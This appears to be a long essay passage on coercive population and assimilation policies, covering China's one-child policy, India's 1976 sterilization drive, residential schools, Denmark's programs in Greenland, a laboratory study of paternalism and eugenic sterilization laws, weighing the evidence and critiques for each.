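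China introduced the one-child limit in 1979. From 1980 to 1983 officials enforced it through "shock drives", fitting women with IUDs after a first birth, sterilizing couples after a second and pushing women to abort a third pregnancy. Penalties for an extra child usually included a 10 to 20 percent cut in the parents' wages for 3 to 14 years and the child's exclusion from public school. Families who stopped at one got allowances and easier access to housing, jobs and health care. Some parents who wanted a son neglected or killed baby girls. In 1984 the government began letting rural couples in some provinces have a second child if the first was a girl, and 18 provinces had this rule by the end of 1989.

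In the late 1980s the central government tied local officials' promotion to their birth figures. Fines rose, and fertility fell again in the early 1990s, to between 1.5 and 1.6 births per woman. But the pressure also made the figures less reliable, because it gave parents facing ruinous fines good reason to hide a child and officials hoping for promotion good reason not to look. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests for similar reasons in 1958.

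By the early 2000s, the 2000 census and several surveys showed that fertility in China had dropped well below replacement. The national birth-control agency refused to accept this, even from its own surveys, and insisted that fertility was higher and might rebound. Its doubts had some basis, because many births went unreported. But demographers who shared those doubts checked the numbers against other sources and still found fertility below replacement. The agency existed only to control births, so it had a lot to lose by agreeing. The one-child limits stayed in place until 2015.

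### How many births did the one-child policy prevent?

Chinese officials have long said that their birth policies prevented 400 million births. *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar* (Hvistendahl, 2017) traces the number to a study that the agency commissioned in the 1990s. The study extended the 1950–1970 trend in the birth rate in a straight line to 1998, which gave 28.4 births per 1,000 people. The actual rate that year was 15.6. Adding up the differences for every year since 1970 gave 338 million missing births, and the agency raised this to 400 million for the period up to 2005. In 2009 officials began counting from 1980 instead of 1970 without changing the total, which credited the one-child policy with the entire effect of the 1970s campaign.

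Gietel-Basten and colleagues tried to build a better counterfactual using synthetic control, a method that mixes other countries in the proportions that best match China before a policy began, then follows the same mixture afterwards. They matched on fertility, income, schooling, life expectancy and several other measures. The mixture for the 1973 policy was mostly India, Jordan, Thailand and Ireland, and the comparison suggests that "later, longer, fewer" left China with about 85 million fewer people by the end of the 1970s. For the one-child policy, they matched China as it was between 1973 and 1979, so that the mixture would represent a China that kept the earlier policy. The best match was 75% South Korea and 16% Thailand. The mixture's fertility after 1979 did not differ from China's by more than chance could explain, and in 2015 the mixture had 70 million fewer people than the real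 China.

Goodkind (2019), in *Formal comment on “Assessing the impact of the ‘one-child policy’ in China”*, objects that South Korea was then developing faster than almost any other country. He adds that the researchers dropped 123 countries because of missing data, and that fertility in those countries was on average more than one child higher than in the ones they kept. These are good objections. Liu and colleagues left South Korea out because it had its own population policy. They estimate that China's whole program prevented between 164 and 268 million births from 1971 to 2016, and they too find that the effect was weak after the late 1980s.

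Goodkind's own estimate is much larger. In *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (2017), he compared China with 16 countries whose birth rates had been close to its own in 1970. He estimated that if China's fertility had fallen only as fast as theirs, it would have had 520 million more people by 2015. This figure includes both the people who were never born and the children and grandchildren they would have had. He attributed about 120 million to the 1970s campaign and the remaining 400 million to the one-child program.

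That split assumes that fertility would have jumped after 1979 if the government had not tightened the limit. Goodkind gives several reasons to expect this. Women who had postponed children in the 1970s would have wanted to catch up. The communes were breaking up, which made pregnancies harder to monitor and left parents more dependent on their children in old age. The government also relaxed its marriage rules in 1980, so young people rushed to marry.

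Wang and colleagues reran Goodkind's projection and could reproduce the 400 million only if fertility rose from 2.8 children per woman in 1979 to 4.6 in 1980. Goodkind told Hvistendahl that he had assumed 4.0, roughly Taiwan's level ten years after its fertility matched China's 1970 level. Even that rise is more than twice the one at the start of the American baby boom, when fertility rose by less than half a child in a year. Wang and colleagues add that the marriage rules changed because of the one-child policy, so a China without the policy would probably have kept the old ones. They also think Goodkind should have compared the one-child policy with a continuation of the 1970s policy, which was the realistic alternative, since nobody expected China to give up birth control altogether.

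| Source | Assumed course of a China without the policy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Official study | Birth rate follows its 1950–1970 trend | 338 million fewer births by 1998, whole program |
| Gietel-Basten and colleagues | Keeps the 1973 policy, then develops mostly like South Korea | No significant effect of the one-child policy |
| Liu and colleagues | Develops like a mixture of other Asian or developing countries, without South Korea | 164–268 million fewer births by 2016, whole program |
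| Goodkind | Fertility jumps after 1979, then falls as in 16 other countries | About 400 million fewer people by 2015, one-child program |
| Wang and colleagues, rerunning Goodkind's model | Fertility rises only to between 3.0 and 3.5 in 1980, then falls as in the 16 countries or Vietnam | 130–239 million fewer people by 2015, one-child program |

Wang and colleagues do not endorse the numbers in the last row, and say that no simple projection can produce an accurate figure. Their criticism of Goodkind is close to the usual criticism of Song, that he assumed a fertility rate and projected it forward for decades.

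The 400 million figure seems too high, because it requires a jump that few countries have come near, but the rules do seem to have had some effect. Goodkind cites research finding that parents in areas with double the fines had 0.3 to 0.4 fewer children. And when Gietel-Basten and colleagues compared China only with countries that earlier researchers had considered similar, their test didn't detect even the 1973 policy, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

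Goodkind also asks how the program could have done so much harm if it had no significant impact on childbearing. His account of the 1980s suggests an answer. Earlier marriages brought a surge of first births, which partly offset the fall in second and later ones, so the government could force a great many women to end pregnancies while the national birth rate barely changed. Nearly a quarter of Chinese women were sterilized in the early 1980s, by his figures, but fertility was about as high in the middle of the decade as at its start.

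### After the limits came off

China's government allowed more couples a second child from 2013 and all couples from 2016. Births rose briefly, then fell to 15.2 million in 2018, the fewest since 1960. In 2021 the government raised the limit to three and abolished the fines. In 2025 it began paying parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. The statistics bureau counted 7.9 million births that year, about half as many as in 2018. Fertility is now around one child per woman, the level planners sought in 1979, and the population has shrunk every year since 2022.

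Gietel-Basten and colleagues think the weak response fits their result, because people who would have had small families anyway do not have larger ones when the rules change. Fertility in Taiwan, Singapore and South Korea fell just as low without a one-child rule. Goodkind replies that these places were much richer when their fertility fell that low. Taiwan reached 1.5 children per woman in 2001, when its income per person was nine times China's. He also suspects that decades of enforcement taught Chinese parents to want one child, in which case we can't infer from their present choices what they would have chosen without that enforcement.

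Better data would have helped China in 1980, but probably not enough to prevent the one-child policy. An honest forecast would have been about 1.5 billion people instead of 4.3 billion, and Song would have lost his most frightening number. But 1.5 billion was still well over the official target and twice what Song thought the land could support, so a determined government could have gone ahead. It had already heard that villagers would resist, and why. By the early 2000s it also had the census, and it kept the policy for more than another decade.

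### India's sterilization quotas

India's government relied on a much simpler number, the count of sterilizations. In June 1975 it offered people radios or money to be sterilized, but fewer accepted than its targets required. The same month, a court convicted the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, of electoral malpractice, and she declared a national Emergency that suspended civil liberties. She moved family planning from state to central control, and a sterilization drive began in April 1976.

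Singh and Vincent (2026), in *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence*, describe how each level of government put pressure on the one below. The central government gave each state a sterilization quota based on its past numbers and made aid depend on the results. States passed the quotas on to their districts. Indira Gandhi's son Sanjay, who ran the drive, toured the districts to press local officials, and some who met their targets received gold medals. Others probably complied out of fear, since the government was jailing its opponents without trial. States could withhold pay and promotions from their employees, including schoolteachers, until they accepted sterilization or met a quota of their own. Other people needed a sterilization certificate to get a ration card, housing, irrigation or public health care. Where these measures did not bring in enough men, the police used weapons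 and tear gas and took men to the sterilization camps by force.

Doctors in India sterilized 8.3 million people in 1976–77, including 6.2 million by vasectomy, up from about 1.5 million vasectomies the year before. Officials concentrated on men because a vasectomy is quicker and less invasive than sterilizing a woman, and because men were more likely to have government jobs that the state could threaten to take away. One man later recalled that he had no time to think and agreed because he had a family to support.

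The government wanted fewer births, but it set quotas for sterilizations, and the number of operations soon became a poor measure of births prevented. A vasectomy on an elderly widower counted as much as one on a young father of three. The Shah Commission, an official inquiry held after the Emergency, recorded 548 sterilizations of unmarried men and nearly 2,000 deaths from botched surgery. These abuses could happen without anyone in Delhi intending them, because a teacher who needed his salary had to find a certain number of men, and his superiors had no reason to ask who they were.

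### Births and violence afterwards

Singh and Vincent used police records from 199 districts between 1972 and 2013 to compare how crime changed in high-coercion districts and in the others. They measured coercion by how sharply the share of couples undergoing sterilization rose between 1975–76 and 1976–77. In the median district, that share rose to 4.4 times the previous year's level, and they classed districts with larger increases as high-coercion.

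Murders rose by about 17% more in the high-coercion districts, or 8 a year per million people. Reported rapes rose by about 33% more, or 7 per million. Theft and other property crimes did not rise. The increase in murder lasted until about 2006. Most of the people arrested for these crimes in later years were too young to have been targets of the drive, so any effect must have spread through families and communities. Singh and Vincent suggest that the campaign humiliated men and that this made violence more acceptable. In later surveys, women in the high-coercion districts reported less freedom of movement, and men reported less satisfaction with their lives. Singh and Vincent treat this evidence as descriptive, and the surveys on violence by husbands gave mixed results.

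Police records include only the crimes that someone reports and an officer writes down. This matters most for rape. Reported rapes increased mainly in states with more police per person, as we would expect if better recording explained part of the increase. Indian law also did not count rape within marriage. When the researchers gave more weight to populous districts, the estimate for rape became smaller and less certain. Murders are harder to hide, and the murder result held up in both checks.

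Two other doubts also apply to the murder finding. The high-coercion districts were less literate to begin with, although adjusting for this changed little. The crime data also start only four years before the campaign, a short period for checking that crime had been following similar trends in both groups of districts.

Singh and Vincent found no sign that the drive reduced births. They used a 1986–87 survey of about 54,000 households, which listed the children then living at home. In high-coercion districts, parents who already had two or three children before the drive went on to have slightly more than similar parents elsewhere, perhaps because they feared the campaign would return. The 6.2 million vasectomies may still have prevented some births. The study measured coercion by how sharply sterilization rose, so a district that started near zero could show a large rise after few operations.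 When they instead used the share of couples sterilized in 1976–77, families that already had children did have fewer later on. The safest reading is that the extra pressure produced no fall in births that the survey could detect.

India's sterilization campaign lasted ten months. Indira Gandhi called an election in 1977 and lost, and later governments did not repeat the campaign. But parents in the districts it hit hardest later vaccinated fewer of their children. China's leaders faced no such election, and their one-child limits lasted about 35 years.

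Better data would have changed less in India than in China. A register of couples by age and number of children would have shown that some operations were pointless, and officials could have targeted young fathers instead. The drive might then have prevented more births, but the men would still have had to choose between the operation and their wages. The government also knew from the start that most people offered a radio or cash for the operation in 1975 had turned it down. Officials treated those refusals as a shortfall to make up and never asked why people had refused.

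## Imposing the planner's own values: colonial rule and the removal of children

Asking people why they refuse a plan helps only if the planner is willing to accept the answer. Colonial governments often knew that their subjects wanted to keep their own languages, religions and ways of raising children. But many officials saw that attachment as the problem they had come to solve, so learning more about it would not have changed their plans.

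### Mill's exception

Defenders of colonial rule compared it to guardianship, in which an adult decides for a child, in the child's interest, until the child grows up. The Covenant of the League of Nations (1919) applied this idea to territories taken from Germany and the Ottoman Empire. It described their peoples as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and placed them under the tutelage of "advanced nations". Colonial governments justified schools, taxes and compulsory medical campaigns in much the same way.

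Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, had already made the philosophical case. In *On Liberty*, he calls despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aims to improve them and actually does. He thought liberty was of no use to a people until free discussion could improve them. Until then, the best they could hope for was a ruler like Akbar or Charlemagne, and afterwards despotism was no longer justified. This standard is demanding because it requires results as well as good intentions. But nobody can tell in advance whether a despot will meet it, and the despot usually judges the results.

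Mill's exception may rest on a factual error. His principle covers people who can respond to reasons, so it leaves out young children, and he believed that whole nations were in the same position. He was wrong about India, which had courts, schools of philosophy and a long tradition of argument before the East India Company arrived. Without the error, the principle protects Indians as well as the English, and the rest of his argument still stands.

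Mill distrusted interference because outsiders know little about a person's life and have little at stake in it. Both reasons apply even more strongly in a colony. A British official knew less about a Bengali farmer than an English person knew about a neighbour who drank, and had even less to lose from a mistake. Mill knew this, and wrote in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that foreigners cannot judge from their own feelings how a measure will affect the people they govern, and must slowly learn what any capable local knows by instinct. His remedy was to find better-informed planners by leaving India to trained specialists, protected from party politics in Britain.

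Mill took nearly the opposite position on the Mormons of Utah. He detested their polygamy, but when someone proposed a crusade to stamp it out, he replied that no community has "a right to force another to be civilized" unless the victims ask for help.

So the exception does little to weaken Mill's inductive argument, which would have counted against British rule in India too. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to turn the argument into a rule. Mill understood the case against overriding people's choices as well as anyone, yet he exempted the largest override he ever worked on, much as Rose decided that Africville was unique. If a rule makes an exception for people who cannot yet judge for themselves, the planner will decide who those people are and when they have become able to judge.

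Some of the defenders' best examples can be justified without the exception. Before the British banned widow burning in Bengal in 1829, relatives often pressed widows onto the pyre, and Mill's ordinary rule against harming others covers that. The exception matters when the ruler wants to change how people live among themselves, and in those cases the ruler also decides what counts as an improvement.

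### Schools meant to end a culture

In 1879 Nicholas Flood Davin toured boarding schools for Indigenous children in the United States and advised Canada's government to copy them. The policy behind the American schools was known as "aggressive civilization", according to Davin's report, which the writer Wayne Spear quotes. Canada set up three large schools in the west in 1883, and by 1930 it had eighty, according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada, the national inquiry that reported in 2015. About 150,000 children attended over the life of the system. Churches ran the schools for most of that time, and the government paid them for each pupil.

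The planners stated their aim openly. Canada's top official for Indian affairs said in 1920 that the work would continue until every Indian in the country "has been absorbed into the body politic". In his 2008 apology, quoted in Indigenous Foundations' *The Residential School System* (2009), the prime minister said the schools had set out to isolate children from their families and cultures and to assimilate them. Many of the people involved sincerely thought this was kind. Missionaries believed they were saving souls, and officials expected children who kept the old ways to stay poor.

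From 1920 the law required Indian children aged 7 to 15 to attend whatever school the government chose for them. Truancy officers could take children from their homes. Parents who resisted could be fined or imprisoned, and after 1945 they could also lose a monthly family allowance. In *The Long Term Effects of Forcible Assimilation Policy*, Feir (2013) describes parents who wanted an education for their children but mostly did not want this kind. Pupils typically spent half the day on lessons and religion and the other half on manual work. Staff punished children for speaking their own languages, sometimes with beatings that left permanent scars, and some pushed needles into children's tongues.

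The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada counted about 3,200 deaths at the country's residential schools. For nearly a third of them, the schools and the government had not recorded the child's name. Tuberculosis was the most common known cause. The government knew of the danger by 1907, when its medical inspector, Peter Bryce, surveyed 15 schools and reported that about a quarter of the pupils they had taken in were dead. Bryce later recommended that the government take over the schools from the churches, but the government rejected the plan. The commission concluded that the schools were central to a policy of "cultural genocide", meaning the destruction of what allows a group to continue as a group.

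In the United States, the army officer Richard Henry Pratt, who founded the best-known boarding school, summed up his aim as "Kill the Indian in him, and save the man". A federal investigation that ended in 2024 identified 417 schools that the government had run or supported between 1819 and 1969. Investigators confirmed at least 973 deaths and said the true number was probably higher. The government had been warned here too, since a 1928 report it had commissioned called the care of children in the schools grossly inadequate.

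Australian officials placed Indigenous children in institutions or with white families. They often chose children with some white ancestry, whom they expected to merge into the white population. *Bringing Them Home* (1997), the report of a national inquiry, estimated that from 1910 to 1970 governments took between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children from their families. Nearly a fifth of the witnesses who had lived in institutions said they were physically assaulted there.

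The deaths and beatings were failures even by the standards of officials who wanted to turn the children into Canadian farmhands and housemaids. The facts were available, as they were in Halifax, but the people with the most reason to act on them had no power to do so. If parents had been free to keep their children at home, the deadliest schools would soon have had empty beds, and the government would have had to improve or close them.

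### What the schools did for the survivors

If we set aside the deaths and abuse, it is harder to tell whether the schools benefited the children. Feir tried to measure part of the answer using a 1991 survey of Indigenous people in Canada, looking at registered members of Indian bands aged 20 to 65 in the four western provinces. A simple comparison suggests that the schools failed at all their aims, including assimilation. Former pupils were no more likely to have finished high school than those who had not attended, less likely to have a job, and more likely to take part in traditional activities.

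That comparison is misleading because the former pupils were about nine years older on average, and officials tended to take children from poorer and more traditional homes. From the 1950s to the mid-1960s, officials classed between 40 and 75 percent of the pupils as neglected, though in many cases they had probably just misunderstood how the family lived.

To get around this, Feir used a dispute between the government and the Catholic Church. After 1945 the government wanted to close the schools, and their share of Indigenous pupils fell from more than half to less than a fifth by 1965. The Church resisted most where it had few other institutions for reaching Indigenous families. It had more of them in areas where many non-Indigenous residents were Catholic, so attendance fell faster there. This difference in timing had little to do with a child's home, so Feir could use it to estimate the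 effect of attending a school.

| | Former pupils | Others | Estimated effect of attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished high school | 48% | 49% | +17 points (among those who reached high school) |
| Employed | 39% | 49% | about +15 points |
| Received government transfers | 37% | 27% | −16 points |
| Lived in an Aboriginal community | 56% | 35% | −16 points |
| Took part in traditional activities | 15% | 7% | −10 points |

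Former pupils were also about 8 percentage points less likely to speak an Aboriginal language at home, which is a large effect because only about a fifth of them did.

The method assumes that nothing else was changing faster in the heavily Catholic areas. If discrimination against Indigenous workers was fading faster there, for example, the estimates would be wrong. Feir got similar results from a different method, based on when the nearest school closed and how far away it was. The closures made almost no difference to non-Indigenous people living nearby, which suggests that her results do not just reflect changes in the local economy. But the survey could not include the children who died, and it left out people in prison and people without homes. If the schools drove some pupils into prison or homelessness, the gains look larger than they were.

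The alternatives were also bad. The day schools in Aboriginal communities were short of money and qualified teachers, and the same churches often ran them. Some children who lived at home and attended public schools travelled two hours each way. Few children had a decent school nearby that their parents were free to refuse, so Feir's results cannot show whether such a school would have taught them as much without taking them from their families.

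The harsh treatment doesn't seem to have achieved even what its defenders wanted. Feir compared pupils with children who had also left home for school but lived elsewhere, mostly with non-Indigenous people. Those children were, if anything, more assimilated than the pupils. Living together may have helped the pupils keep some of the culture that the staff were trying to beat out of them. At the schools with the most abuse claims for their size, the economic gains disappeared but the loss of culture remained, although this finding rests on only about 70 people.

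American evidence is similar. Marginal Revolution's *The long-term effects of American Indian boarding schools* (2017) reprints the abstract of a study by the economist Matthew Gregg, who compared reservations by the share of their children sent to distant boarding schools between 1911 and 1932. Reservations that sent a larger share now have higher incomes, less poverty and more high-school graduates, and more of their residents speak only English. In Australia, a 1994 survey found that people whom officials had removed as children were no better educated and no more likely to work than those who had not been removed. But the survey made only a simple comparison between the two groups, and that kind of comparison gave misleading results in Canada.

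The effect on later generations is less clear. *An Economic Analysis of the Treaty Right to Education*, a thesis on Canada, reports that the descendants of former pupils tend to have less schooling. This correlation may partly reflect the poverty of the families from which officials took children.

### Whose values do the weighing

An official and a parent could accept every number in Feir's table and still disagree about whether the schools worked. The government wanted fewer people to live on reserves and fewer to speak Cree, so it would have counted those declines as successes along with the jobs, while most parents would have counted the declines as losses.

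Feir reports the gains and losses side by side without adding them up, which would require deciding how many jobs are worth one child who can no longer talk to her grandmother. An economist might suggest asking the people concerned what they would give up to keep the language, but parents and former pupils might answer differently. The parents could have answered before their children left. Former pupils know more about both ways of life, but the schools helped to form their opinions, as Tanzania's schools did. Each child who lost the language also made it less useful to the remaining speakers, who had one fewer person to talk to.

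The parents' view was easy to discover. The government had promised schools in several of the western treaties, so Indigenous leaders clearly wanted their children to learn English and arithmetic. They objected to having the children taken away and taught to despise their families. The government could have offered the lessons without removing the children, but its purpose required removing them.

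### Denmark's programs in Greenland

Denmark tried something similar on a much smaller scale in 1951, when its officials, working with Danish charities, took 22 Inuit children from Greenland to Denmark. Most were about six years old. The officials hoped to raise a Danish-speaking elite that would help modernize the colony. They had looked for orphans, but many of the children had a living parent. After more than a year in Danish foster homes, six stayed in Denmark to be adopted. The other 16 went back to Greenland, where officials put them in a children's home instead of returning them to their families. By then, many of them no longer shared a language with their mothers. The prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, apologized in 2020, and in 2022 the state paid 250,000 kroner to each of the six of the 22 who were still alive.

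Radio Canada International's *Contraception forced on over 350 Greenlandic women, girls by Danish officials* describes a more recent way of separating families. Danish authorities tested parents' competence, and some Greenlandic parents lost their children as a result. Denmark stopped using the tests on Greenlandic families in 2025. If a test treats Danish child-rearing habits as the standard, careful examiners will only measure more exactly how far a family departs from those habits.

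The campaign to fit women with intrauterine devices without their consent was far larger. Its planners' motives remain in dispute, but the women's accounts show what the campaign took from them. Danish and Greenlandic researchers published an independent investigation in 2025, Jensen, Jensen and colleagues' *Uvildig udredning af antikonceptionspraksis i Kalaallit Nunaat i perioden 1960-1991*. They heard from 354 women, some of whom had been 12 or younger at the time. According to The Independent, the report covers 488 incidents, since some women described more than one. Doctors had given some of the women hormone injections. Half of the fertile women in Greenland reportedly received the devices, according to AP.

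Some of those women would probably have accepted contraception if a doctor had offered it. A clinic that explained the device and let patients refuse would have served them just as well and spared the women who didn't want it. Officials could also have learned from such a clinic how many women wanted smaller families. Naaja Nathanielsen, a Greenlandic member of the Danish parliament, told Baker (2026), in *Denmark passes compensation bill for thousands of Inuit in Greenland*, that many women today seek abortions instead of using contraception, which she attributes to the trauma of the campaign. This is a politician's impression and nobody has shown the link, but if she is right, the campaign undermined the family planning it was meant to promote.

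The governments of Denmark and Greenland apologized in August 2025, just before the investigation came out. *Denmark apologizes for abuse of Greenlandic Indigenous women* (Parrock and Martin, 2025) reports that Frederiksen travelled to Greenland that September to apologize in person. Denmark settled a lawsuit by 143 women, and in the summer of 2026 it approved a law that pays each victim 300,000 kroner, about $46,500. More than 1,000 women applied in the first four months, and 314 had received the money by early November, according to B.T.'s *14 grønlandske kvinder har fået afslag på godtgørelse i spiralsag* (2026). Three of the 14 rejected applicants had their devices fitted after 1991. By then Greenland was running its own health service, which had continued the practice for a time.

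The women received compensation only after decades of silence. Greenland's other member of the Danish parliament, Qarsoq Høegh-Dam, pointed out that some had died in the year between the apology and the law. EJIL: Talk!'s *Repairing and Re-pairing* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that the debate over whether the campaign was genocide has drawn attention away from how to repair the harm.

### Planners who assume that others want what they want

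People can confuse their own ideals with someone else's good outside colonial rule too. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, studied this in a laboratory, where they could rule out profit and racial contempt as motives. They asked 303 people in Cologne, whom I will call planners, to decide which payments another participant could choose from. In one round the options were €15 in six months; €2 today and €12 in six months; or €4 today and €2 in six months. Waiting always paid more in total. The planners gained nothing by allowing or removing an option, and they could send advice instead of removing one.

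Participants who could restrict someone else's choices removed the least patient option about a third of the time and the most patient one only 5% of the time. When they had restricted someone's choices, they said 65% of the time that the smaller menu was better for that person. In the main rounds, 38% of participants never removed an option.

The planners had made similar choices for themselves before the session, so the researchers could compare each planner's own patience with the limits they set for others. The most patient planners were the strictest. Among planners who ever restricted anyone, the most patient let the other person take about €1 less today than the least patient did, when the largest possible difference was €5. The planners seem to have been holding others to their own ideals. If they had been protecting others from a weakness they struggled with themselves, the least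 patient planners would have been the strictest.

Planners also misjudged how many people they were overruling. They tended to expect others to choose as they would, so a patient planner thought a strict rule would constrain hardly anyone. Among planners who restricted others, 29.5% of the most patient quarter underestimated how often their rules would constrain someone, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter.

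In some rounds, the planners learned how the other person had described himself, and they allowed more impatience to someone who said he was impatient and happy about it than to someone who regretted it. But Ambuehl and colleagues found that neither this information nor learning what other people had actually chosen weakened the planners' tendency to project their own ideals onto others.

The sums were small, and the impatient options were such bad deals that removing them may have done some good. The planners were also ordinary participants, and the researchers say they would like to test doctors and policymakers. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers asked the German participants about real policies for Switzerland, which would not affect them. Non-smokers were more supportive of a higher tobacco tax, and people who seldom binge drank were more supportive of a higher alcohol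 tax.

### A planner who knew what people wanted

In the mathematical model that Ambuehl and colleagues use to interpret their experiment, the planner judges for herself what is best for another person and wants him to end up with it. She leaves him some choice only because she might be wrong about what that is. More information therefore makes her stricter, and if she knew everything about him, she would pick one option and remove all the others.

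A planner who adopted people's own goals would act very differently. If such a planner, perhaps an AI that accurately predicts preferences, learned that a Cree mother wanted her son to learn English and come home every evening, it would build a day school and would not need a truancy officer. It would also learn how much she cared about making the decision herself. Ambuehl and colleagues cite several experiments in which people gave up money to keep control of a choice.

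Such a planner would still have a few reasons to override people. Someone who wants to stay healthy may be about to drink from a poisoned well, though a warning is usually enough. A gambler may want to stop and be unable to, but he can ask the casino in advance to turn him away. When people's wishes conflict, somebody has to settle the dispute, but then the justification is no longer the good of the person being overridden. None of these reasons would have justified taking 150,000 children from their parents to change what the children valued.

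Children are the hardest case because their upbringing helps shape what they will want. A boy raised in Cree may grow up glad of it, but he may be equally glad if he is raised in English at a kind and well-run boarding school. A planner could predict both reactions perfectly and still not know which life to give him, because the boy's preferences depend on the choice. Whoever chooses has to use their own idea of a good life. Parents do this too, and some do it badly, but they usually know the child and have to live with the result, whereas the officials in Ottawa chose for thousands of children they had never met.

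## Eugenic sterilization: why known objections did not stop it

Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's inherited qualities by influencing who reproduces. Governments used it to justify sterilizing people from 1907 until 1996. These programs are a good test of the knowledge explanation because they relied on a scientific theory, and we can date both the laws and the published objections. If ignorance caused the harm, the laws should have weakened as the objections spread.

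### The theory and its supporters

Francis Galton, an English polymath, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. In 1900 biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas, which showed that some traits depend on separate factors, now called genes. A recessive trait appears only in people who inherit the version of the gene that causes it from both parents. People who inherit it from only one parent are carriers, who don't show the trait but can pass it on.

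Charles Davenport, a leading American geneticist, thought that "feeblemindedness" was inherited in roughly this way. The label covered people with learning disabilities and many others who had done badly in life. In 1912 he predicted that keeping such people apart during their childbearing years would reduce "the crop of defectives" to "practically nothing" in a single generation. The political scientist Diane Paul quotes this prediction in *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses* (Paul, 2001). Davenport also expected much of the country's crime and poverty to disappear.

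Many of the best scientists of the time agreed with the aim. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) describes the links between eugenics and British genetics. Reginald Punnett, Cambridge's professor of genetics, wrote in an early textbook that "Education is to man what manure is to the pea", meaning that it helps the individual but not the offspring. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, worked part-time for London's eugenics society early in his career.

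Supporters also came from across the political spectrum. Fisher was a conservative, and Arthur Balfour, a former Conservative prime minister, welcomed delegates to the first international eugenics congress in 1912. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, later a Communist, thought American eugenics had about as much basis in science as the Inquisition had in the gospels, but he remained open to a fairer kind of eugenics all his life. Social Democrats governed Sweden for nearly all the years its sterilization law was in force, and socialists helped write Japan's law.

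### The laws and the people they selected

Indiana passed the first American sterilization law in 1907, and about thirty states eventually had one. Between 1907 and 1940, according to *Can Psychiatry be Misused Again?*, doctors in the United States sterilized 18,552 people classed as insane, half of them in California. The total, including people classed as feebleminded, passed 60,000 by the 1970s.

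Virginia's 1924 law let the state sterilize people in its institutions if officials judged their insanity or feeblemindedness to be hereditary. One institution chose Carrie Buck, who was 18, to test the law in court. Her foster parents had sent her there after she became pregnant. She later said that their nephew had raped her. Her mother was already an inmate, and a social worker testified that Carrie's baby, then about seven months old, looked "not quite normal". Harry Laughlin, who worked for Davenport, gave an expert opinion on Carrie's heredity without meeting her. Her own lawyer had sat on the institution's board, and he called no witnesses, although her school records showed ordinary progress.

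In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilization law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." The third generation was Carrie Buck's baby, Vivian, who later made the honor roll at school before she died at eight.

Sweden's law, in force from 1935 to 1975, let doctors sterilize some patients without their consent, as *Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists* notes. About 63,000 people had the operation in those years, over 90% of them women. Many had agreed, but a government inquiry in 2000 estimated that the authorities had forced the operation on about 21,000 people and pressured another 6,000 into agreeing. Officials selected people with learning disabilities or mental illness and, from 1941, people whose way of life they considered antisocial. Some women had to accept sterilization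 to get an abortion or to leave an institution.

Japan's Eugenic Protection Law, in force from 1948 to 1996, aimed to prevent the birth of "inferior" offspring. Doctors sterilized about 25,000 people under it, about 16,500 of them without their consent. Government guidance permitted restraint, anaesthetics and deception, and some patients thought they were having their appendix removed. In Akita prefecture, the youngest victim in the surviving records was a 13-year-old girl, according to voice 声's *過去のことだと言えるだろうか* (2026).

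Nazi Germany sterilized about 400,000 people under a law of 1933 and began murdering disabled patients in 1939. The Nazis treated their victims as a burden on the community or as no part of it, so the German program can hardly be called benevolent, although Fisher wrote in 1948 that the Nazis had "sincerely wished to benefit the German racial stock". The American, Swedish and Japanese programs are better evidence about planners who meant well, though many of their officials also cared a good deal about saving money.

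### How slowly selection works

The best-known scientific objection to eugenic sterilization rests on arithmetic that G. H. Hardy and Wilhelm Weinberg worked out independently in 1908. Suppose a single recessive gene causes a trait and people choose partners without regard to it. If *q* is the fraction of all copies of the gene in the population that are faulty, then a fraction *q*² of people have two faulty copies and therefore the trait, and 2*q*(1 − *q*) have one faulty copy and are carriers. If 1 person in 100 has the trait, *q* is 0.1 and 18 people in 100 are carriers, so nine-tenths of the faulty copies are in people who seem healthy.

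Now suppose the state sterilizes every affected person before they have children. The remaining parents are the carriers and the people with no faulty copy, who together make up 1 − *q*² of the population. Half of each carrier's copies are faulty, so the faulty fraction among these parents, and among their children, is

*q*(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*²) = *q* ÷ (1 + *q*).

After *n* generations of this, a starting fraction *q*₀ falls to *q*₀ ÷ (1 + *n* × *q*₀), so 1/*q* rises by exactly one each generation. When 1 person in 100 is affected, 1/*q* is 10. It has to reach about 32 before only 1 person in 1,000 is affected, which takes about 22 generations.

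| Affected people | Faulty fraction (*q*) | Carriers per affected person | Generations of sterilization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 18 | (start) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.2% | 61 | 22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 198 | 90 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 630 | 306 |

Ninety generations is well over 2,000 years. Sterilization reduces a trait more slowly as the trait becomes rarer, because it removes only the copies of the gene in affected people, and a growing share of the copies is in unaffected carriers.

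Punnett published this kind of calculation in 1917, with Hardy's help. Starting from an estimate that 3 people in 1,000 were feebleminded, he reckoned it would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years, to reduce the figure to 1 in 100,000. Opponents of sterilization were delighted. But Punnett, a committed eugenicist, concluded that eugenicists would have to find the carriers and restrict their childbearing too.

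Fisher replied in 1924 with the same arithmetic, presented differently. If 1 person in 100 has the trait, one generation of sterilization reduces that to 1 in 121, a fall of 17.4%, and three generations reduce it to 1 in 169, a fall of about 41%. Fisher added that feebleminded people tended to marry each other, which would speed the decline because more of the faulty copies of the gene would be in people whom officials could identify. Both men's mathematics was correct, but the formula can't determine whether a 17% reduction is worth forcing an operation on 1 person in 100.

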